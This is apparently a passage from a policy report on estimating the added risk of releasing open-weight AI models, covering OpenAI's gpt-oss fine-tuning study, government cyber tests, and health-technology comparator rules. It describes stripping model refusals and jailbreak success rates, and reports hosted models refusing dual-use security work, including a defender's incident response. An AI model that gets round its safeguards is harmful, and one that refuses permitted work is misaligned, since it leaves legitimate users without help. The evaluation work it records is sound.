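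Scores also depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability. A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous capabilities rose substantially, and they rose more in larger models. Testers who leave a comparison model's safeguards in place therefore underestimate what people can already do with it, and the error is probably largest for the big models that set the baseline.

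The choice of tests can lead a developer to underestimate the risk a new model adds. Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models keep pace with hosted ones on prominent benchmarks but fall well short as agents, which have to work through varied situations on their own. If he is right, a new model that is an unusually good agent could score no higher than open-weight models on question-and-answer tests and still add a good deal of risk.

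### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues studied the larger model before its release, and their paper is the most detailed public example of comparing a new model with open-weight models already released.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because an attacker can train the refusals away. They instead made altered copies of gpt-oss that were as dangerous as they could manage, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained one copy further on biology and web browsing and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in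 the millions of dollars who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

OpenAI's team used three open-weight comparators: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It gave them no further training, used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals, and ran them without web access. To estimate what an open-weight model could do with browsing, the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted research tool whose maker had implied that it was built on DeepSeek R1. The remaining comparator was an internal version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that doesn't refuse requests. It represented the most an attacker might get from a hosted model by working around its safeguards.

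### The biology results

One of the four main biology tests used multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the kind people normally pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues. Another required long written answers about creating biological threats. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, tested whether the model could find what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not online.

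Wallace and colleagues present the scores in charts, so the percentages below come from a machine-made summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They need some caution, because the summary puts the trained gpt-oss about one point behind o3 on tacit knowledge, while the paper's text puts it one point ahead.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
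|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 (refused) | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, after further training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, without refusals | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

The trained gpt-oss was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On the long answers, its score was within the margin of error of all three open comparators. But on TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the trained gpt-oss beat every open comparator by a statistically significant margin. All the models scored below the expert benchmarks on the two troubleshooting tests, 54% for ProtocolQA and 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench.

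SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. Wallace and colleagues report that on average the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with browsing. Perplexity's tool stood in for DeepSeek with browsing. In the Papernotes figures, gpt-oss leads Perplexity's tool by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points on three of the tests but trails it by 8.4 on virology troubleshooting. If those figures are right, the average lead over the four tests is only about one point. Perplexity's tool is also a weak stand-in, because outsiders don't know which version of DeepSeek it used or what else the company had done to the model.

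### The cyber results

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. They saw no need for another comparator because they considered even the strongest released models far below the level of concern. This half of the study therefore does not show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open-weight models of the time.

The tests were five simulated networks and "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. On the professional-level challenges, the trained gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI writes in the model card that hints did not help either, while Wallace and colleagues imply that they sometimes did.

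Further training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped the trained model make progress in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Other methods of drawing out the model's ability added no more than four points.

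An attacker can also keep trying, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how far that would go. They fitted this formula to the scores:

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model repeating its mistakes. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. With an α of 0.5, that chance would be 16%. Wallace and colleagues calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

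### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI drew two conclusions before publishing the weights. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the model's own ability and decided that even the trained versions of gpt-oss fell short of "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The comparison with open-weight models supported the other conclusion, that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could do in biology with such models.

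Wallace and colleagues stated the second conclusion a little more cautiously. They wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability and that the results had contributed to the decision to release it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference to the release decision in the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The abstract now says that the results led them to believe that the net new harm "is limited", although the study measured only test scores and not harm.

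### Unequal elicitation

OpenAI gave gpt-oss further training and a browser and gave the open comparators neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they could not afford to train every comparator and were therefore underestimating what the others could do at worst. The effect on the comparison is easy to write down. Call the points that a model would have gained from full elicitation its missing points, and the gap between two fully elicited models the true gap. Then:

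*measured gap = true gap + comparator's missing points − new model's missing points*

The second term makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the comparators than it was. The size of the error is unknown, but the original gpt-oss allows a rough check because OpenAI tested it under nearly the same conditions as the comparators, which also had no further training. If further training would have helped every model equally, the true gap would equal the gap between the original gpt-oss and the comparators. The table compares that gap with the measured one, using the Papernotes figures. It omits the long answers, which the original gpt-oss refused to give.

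| Test | Trained gpt-oss minus best open comparator | Original gpt-oss minus best open comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | +1.1 | −6.6 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +7.3 | +4.6 |

If we assume equal gains from the same treatment, the small lead on tacit knowledge becomes a clear deficit. More than half of the lead on TroubleshootingBench remains, so unequal treatment does not fully explain it. The assumption is only a guess, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on reasoning and tool use, and a model with less of that training might have gained more.

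This bias made the comparison more cautious for OpenAI's purpose. If gpt-oss does not pull far ahead even with an unfair advantage, it probably would not do so in a fair test. Wallace and colleagues make this argument and add that a rival that outscores gpt-oss under these conditions is very likely more capable.

The third term in the formula weakens that reassurance. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the full ability of gpt-oss. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although an attacker might find and add such material. Any missing points make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The comparison errs on the side of caution only if the comparators had more missing points than gpt-oss. That is likely, because gpt-oss received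 much more effort, but nobody has measured it.

The same scores would mislead a government that wants to know how dangerous existing open-weight models are, because they understate what DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen can do. A developer could also reverse the imbalance by comparing its own untrained model with the trained gpt-oss, which would make its model look safer than it is. Unequal elicitation is tolerable in a release decision only when the new model gets more of the effort.

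### A target that moved during the study

One objection to the study is that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by a standard it had set itself and changed during the study. OpenAI's own account supports the claim that the standard changed. The main comparator was originally DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss generally did better than an untrained R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI added them, ran its own follow-up tests and concluded that they were competitive with the trained gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished its analysis and did not test them.

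OpenAI was right to add the new models. A current-models baseline should include every model that people can download on the day of release, and leaving out two strong ones would have exaggerated the marginal risk. But OpenAI had not published a rule for choosing comparators or said how large a lead would count as "significantly" advancing the frontier. Adding a model can raise the highest open-weight score but never lower it, so a developer that dislikes its first result can wait for a stronger rival model and run the comparison again. A developer that announced the margin and a cut-off date for comparators in advance could still wait, but outsiders would be able to see that it had.

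The second part of the objection is only partly fair, because OpenAI did bring in outside reviewers. It received 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. But METR (2025), which made 17 of the 22, describes a narrow assignment. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the review before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

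METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for "High" capability; it did not complain about the changing list of comparators. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share or explain them. The threshold mattered a great deal because, by METR's account, o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Outsiders could not tell how much the verdict on gpt-oss depended on that one test.

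### Inkling and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A year later, the US company Thinking Machines used a similar comparison for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that neither is among the most capable models, so the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company tested the models itself, commissioned four outside organizations to probe them, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case ability. In the internal tests, both models performed similarly to other open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

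Thinking Machines' assessment goes further than OpenAI's by also considering whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". Inkling works with images and audio as well as text, and users can readily customize it. Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that their own work looked for marginal risk only in test scores and did not consider how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, within reach of an ordinary laptop. A model that only equals its rivals on tests but runs on much cheaper hardware could give many more people the same ability.

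In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still 48 points above the previous Kimi model's 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Measuring the model's marginal risk would require a different comparison from either of these, with the best open-weight model people could already download that October, tested in the same way.

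The effect of removing material from training may also not last once the weights are public, since an attacker can train a copy on similar material. Removal does not always work in the first place. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. Moonshot's removal did have a measurable effect. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could show how much of that effect would survive a determined attempt at retraining.

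### The 2026 dispute over open weights and hacking

By the summer of 2026, the argument had moved from biology to hacking. In April, Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. AISI's results suggest that a gap remains, though a lag of four or five months gives defenders little time.

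In July, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models prompted an open letter defending open weights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, OpenAI and over a hundred other companies backed the letter, and Anthropic was the most notable company that did not. Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban and regarded open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. It proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in rules that restrict open models, but its proposal would also apply to its own.

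Anthropic wants to test each model directly for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Unlike the gpt-oss comparison, this approach could fail a model even if people could already download an equivalent one. Anthropic also disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its counterexample is biology, where it fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

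Lambert had taken the opposite view on hacking. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been published as an open-weight model in April. He believed the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that he largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it". He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and disruptive period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works.

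He also gives a reason not to equate a discovered flaw with harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is conclusive. Criminals need time to turn a new tool into attacks, and victims often take months to notice them, so a month without visible damage is weak evidence of safety. The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because defenders with access to hosted models were also searching for flaws, and a disclosure may mean that someone fixed a flaw before anyone exploited it. Meanwhile, any developer about to publish a similar model could compare it with GLM-5.3 and truthfully report little added capability, before anyone knew how much harm GLM-5.3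 would do.

### When neither release can be undone

An open-weight model is a more dependable comparator than a hosted one because it will remain available, so a developer can count on the baseline not falling. If the developer chose a rival's hosted model instead, the rival might tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model a month later, and the release would then have added more risk than the developer had calculated.

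But the new model can't be withdrawn either, which makes mistakes in the comparison more harmful. Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds one percentage point to the success rate of some crime, and the true figure is four. If people attempt the crime 1,000 times a year, the model leads to 40 extra successes a year. A developer that hosts the model and discovers the error after three months can shut it down after about ten extra successes. A developer that has published the weights cannot prevent the other 30, or the 40 in each year after that, until better defences or a stronger open-weight model make this one irrelevant. When the margin of error is several points, as in many of OpenAI's tests, a result that would justify a hosted release might not justify an open one.

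Because the release is permanent, a test on release day measures the gap between the new model and its comparator only at that point. People will go on finding better tools and training methods for both. If the new model has more room for improvement, the gap will widen after the decision has been made. METR points out that its review of gpt-oss excluded one way this could happen. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result. The next user could then start from the improved version without having to do that training.

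A developer can reverse a decision to wait. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and that the developer can publish it then. Meanwhile, the developer can offer monitored access through an API, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or give vetted defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws. Each step produces evidence about actual use that tests before release cannot. The company adds that these stages must be quick, because what defenders learn from a model stops being useful once more capable models are available.

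## Comparing with hosted models behind safeguards

A developer about to publish a model's weights can often point to a hosted model that does more, as OpenAI could with o3 when it tested gpt-oss. This is reassuring only if people can already get the hosted model's full ability, which its safeguards are there to prevent. "The best hosted model" can therefore mean three different comparators:

- The public version is the service an ordinary customer uses, with its refusal training, filters and monitoring all working.
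- The jailbroken version is the same service in the hands of someone who has found a way past some of those safeguards.
- The unguarded version is one that the developer prepares for testing, by switching off the filters or training the model not to refuse.

The table extends the invented example from the start of this report, in which 10% of attempts at a crime succeed with a new open-weight model.

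| Version of the hosted model | Question it answers | Attempts that succeed (invented) | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | What help can people get by asking for it? | 4% | +6 points |
| Jailbroken | What help can people get if they work at it and risk a ban? | 8% | +2 points |
| Unguarded | How much ability do the safeguards have to hold back? | 12% | −2 points |

Based on the last row, the developer could truthfully say that a hosted model outperforms its own. But for a criminal who had only the public version, the release would raise the chance of success from 4% to 10%.

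The jailbroken version is usually the fairest baseline for a determined attacker, but it is the hardest to measure reliably. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that work for many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can block these, so a measurement made one week may be wrong the next. Testers often use the unguarded version instead because it is stable and gives an upper limit. This makes the new model seem to add less risk, because few attackers would reach that baseline.

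### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In 2026 SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It looked at the models' ability in hacking and biology and whether they refused tasks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two hosted models in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

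If the question is what the public can get from Opus 4.7, those refusals are a finding. Someone who asked for this kind of help in the way SaferAI did would mostly have gone without it. If the question is how able Opus 4.7 is, they are missing data, and the tester can only put limits on the answer:

*lowest possible score = tasks solved ÷ all tasks*

*highest possible score = (tasks solved + tasks refused) ÷ all tasks*

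Suppose a hosted model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 24 of the other 40. Its ability is between 24% and 84%. An open-weight model that refuses nothing and solves 50 could be anywhere from 26 points ahead of it to 34 points behind.

Testers have two easy ways to handle refused tasks, and both give misleading scores. Counting each refusal as a failure gives the hosted model 24%, which makes a model that refuses often look less capable than it is. Dropping the refused tasks gives it 60%, but a model is most likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, so the remaining 40 are a poor sample of the tasks that matter. SaferAI's estimate of the hacking gap therefore can't use a full score for Opus 4.7 and has to rely more on the comparison with GPT-5.5.

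Testers can sometimes recover the data lost to refusals by repeating the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes getting past occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro with a few more attempts. If a model refuses nearly everything, repeating tasks doesn't help, and the tester needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

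### CAISI's two kinds of test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ability and safeguards separately when it evaluated GLM-5.2 in July. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the ability tests used versions of the hosted US models with "system-level" safeguards (protections around the model, such as filters) disabled. The safeguard tests used the versions open to the public. In both cases, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and added no filters, as a user who had downloaded the weights might do.

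CAISI left every model's refusal training in place even for the ability tests, so the scores could still be a little too low for a model that sometimes refuses.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

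CAISI also combines many tests into a single scale of ability, using a method from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the two determine the chance of success:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. CAISI also looks for the earlier US model with a similar ability. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Across all subjects, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

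Such a lag measures how long the ability has existed, but it is weak evidence of how long criminals have been able to use it. The public could use Opus 4.6 only behind safeguards. When GLM-5.2 came out four months later, people could run a model of similar hacking ability with no filter and nobody watching.

CAISI's safeguard tests had more mixed results than SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI picked the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. It never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for attacks on given software but didn't mark the user as a criminal. Security researchers make such requests too, so an attacker can get the same help by leaving out the motive. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

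The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a jailbroken model may be less useful than an unguarded one. This matters less for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test a copy with its refusals removed, so its results show the least help a competent user could expect.

Two weeks later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3, shortly before its developer Moonshot was due to release the weights. They again disabled the outer safeguards of the US models. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model can take over in 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the strongest models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

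These gaps in ability are large, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. An attacker with the weights would get all 17 steps. The joint test didn't run the public versions on the network, so it doesn't show how many of the 28.5 steps a customer of a US company would get. Without that figure, these results don't show whether Kimi K3 or the stronger hosted models would help an outsider more.

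### The December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's most striking result also comes from models without their usual safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

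| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI told both her publication's readers and its own that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that the results therefore do not reflect public use.

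The tests show what the safeguards have to contain, and what a thief who stole the weights or an employee with access to the unguarded model could do. They are also directly relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which is defined by ability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

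Estimating the risk from the public service also requires knowing how often someone could get the model to do this work with the safeguards on. The added risk from outsiders could be small despite a perfect score if the safeguards stop nearly every attempt. But if an attacker can get around them in an afternoon, the score is a fair guide to what that attacker would obtain. The Zero Energy results are equally consistent with both cases.

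The evidence about ability has limits too. Twelve attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the jump between generations is real.

### What an ability score leaves out

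A model that anyone can download can add risk even if it scores no higher than an existing model with restricted access. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, whereas anyone, including criminals, can download GLM-5.3.

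According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require users to register for their most capable hacking models, while Z.ai only delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A delay gives defenders some time, but afterward everyone has the same access. An identity check can keep out a known criminal for as long as the service exists, though it won't stop someone who uses a stolen identity or works for an approved company.

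*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM. Also, a real attacker would look for techniques suited to Claude. CAISI tests this more fairly by choosing the best of many jailbreaks for each model. Even so, the choice of attacks doesn't easily explain such a wide difference.

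Monitoring and bans matter most for long tasks. Suppose a service has a 1% chance of stopping each message in a hacking session. A single question gets through 99% of the time, but a session of 300 messages, the limit in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, finishes without interruption only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This calculation assumes that each message's chance of being stopped is independent. Wording that has passed a filter once will probably pass again, so the true figure is likely to be higher. But an attacker who is caught may also lose the account and have to start over. Someone running open weights on a private machine faces neither interruptions from monitoring nor bans.

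A hosted model used as a baseline can be withdrawn. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes a June 2026 export restriction, imposed shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, as amounting to a ban on Claude Fable 5.

The open-weight models are cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on whether you compare the price of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) or the cost of completing tasks. The programmer Simon Willison found nine providers selling GLM-5.2, nearly all at $4.40 per million output tokens, which is less than a fifth of the $25 charged for recent Claude Opus models. But GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens. AISI put the cost at $6.12 for GLM-5.2, about two-fifths of the $15.17 for Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models always solved.

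The gap was far wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro solves a task occasionally, this could make it the more dangerous model even with a much lower score. Extra attempts don't help with a task it never solves, though, and on that network it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker hosted model.

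An attacker with the weights could specialize a model in one company's software, and testing the original model wouldn't show what the specialized version can do. Legitimate users benefit from the same freedom. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while responding to an attack in July because a commercial model had refused to help. The public version of a hosted model can therefore be less useful than its score suggests, both for defenders and for attackers.

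Most of these differences make an open-weight model riskier than a hosted model of equal ability, but convenience can make the hosted model riskier. A hosted service needs no special hardware or technical skill, so a badly guarded one might help more beginners than a file of weights that few people can run. The nine providers selling GLM-5.2 have removed much of the difficulty of running it, and any safeguards their customers meet depend on the provider. CAISI did not test those services and warns that they might give different results.

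### The developer's own previous model

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing a new model with their own previous one. They can switch off the same safeguards on both models and give them identical tools and budgets, so this is usually the best-measured comparison available.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on three sets of hacking tests. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". On another set, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, the average rose from 27% to 59%. AISI found the same increase on Zero Energy.

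A change of this size is a good reason to recheck the safeguards, since those that were adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol now have to block much more. The change doesn't show how much risk the release adds to the world, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol was safe enough to serve as a standard.

Comparing a new model's abilities with those of a hosted model can miss a change in who has access to them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Comparing GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's previous model could show how far OpenAI had come, and comparing it with Mythos Preview would show almost no new ability. Neither comparison would capture the main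 change for outsiders, which was that OpenAI offered the public a model about as capable as one that Anthropic had kept to selected organizations.

Success rates also stop showing progress once a model passes every test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model's median run took 64% less time and cost 61% less. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts, and defenders would have less than half as long to notice each one.

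## How health technology assessment chooses a comparator

An AI developer can usually choose what to compare its model with, but when a drug company wants a public health system to pay for its product, a public body often chooses the comparator. These bodies practise health technology assessment (HTA). They judge what a new drug, device or test would add to existing care and, in some countries, whether that addition is worth its price. They have written rules for choosing a comparator, partly because companies have much to gain from a weak one.

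Licensing bodies such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) separately decide whether a drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A company can often get a drug licensed without showing that it is better than the drugs doctors already prescribe. A health system already has those older drugs, so before paying for a new one it needs to know whether the new one is better.

### Population, intervention, comparator and outcome

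Assessors break each question into four parts, together called a PICO: the population who would receive the treatment, the intervention, the comparator and the outcomes that matter. The table applies this frame to a European assessment of a lung cancer drug, described in pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*, and to the laboratory trial in which Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped beginners.

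| Part | Lung cancer drug | AI laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with extensive-stage small cell lung cancer who have finished their initial treatment | Adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Intervention | Lurbinectedin plus atezolizumab | Leading AI models plus the internet |
| Comparator | Atezolizumab alone | The internet alone |
| Outcome | Survival, symptoms and side effects | Completing the three core exercises within eight weeks |

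Changing any row can change the answer. For example, AI helped beginners more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. A developer who reports only that a model "adds little risk" has named the intervention but has not clearly specified the population, comparator or outcome.

### NICE and established practice

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. It begins each evaluation with a scope, a document that sets out the population, the possible comparators and the outcomes. NICE publishes a draft and takes comments for 14 or 28 days. Patient groups, doctors' organizations and the makers of rival drugs can respond, and the rival makers have good reason to object if the draft leaves out a strong comparator.

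At this stage, NICE lists every potentially relevant comparator that is established practice in the NHS. An independent committee later reviews the evidence and decides which of them are most appropriate.

Established practice is determined by what doctors do. A comparator can be a cheap generic, or a drug that doctors prescribe "off-label", meaning for a use its licence doesn't cover. For devices and tests, NICE also accepts "no activity" as the comparator if the NHS currently does nothing. The committee also considers what would happen to patients without treatment, but it normally starts from current care.

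NICE does not accept as a comparator any drug that the NHS is funding provisionally under "managed access", an arrangement that usually lets patients have a promising drug while its maker collects better evidence. This prevents a new product from passing by matching a drug that is still being evaluated. When established practice is poor value for money, the committee considers whether other NICE guidance recommends it, or whether doctors are so used to it that they will continue until something replaces it. If the practice would continue anyway, it is a realistic comparator despite its poor value.

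### The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half of full health counts as 0.5, so four years at that level come to 2.0 QALYs. To judge value for money, NICE uses the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost of each extra QALY:

*ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with comparator)*

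Suppose an old drug costs £10,000 per patient and gives 2.0 QALYs more than no treatment. A new drug costs £30,000 per patient and gives 2.5 QALYs more than no treatment. For simplicity, assume that leaving the patient untreated costs nothing.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug against no treatment | £10,000 | 2.0 | £5,000 |
| New drug against no treatment | £30,000 | 2.5 | £12,000 |
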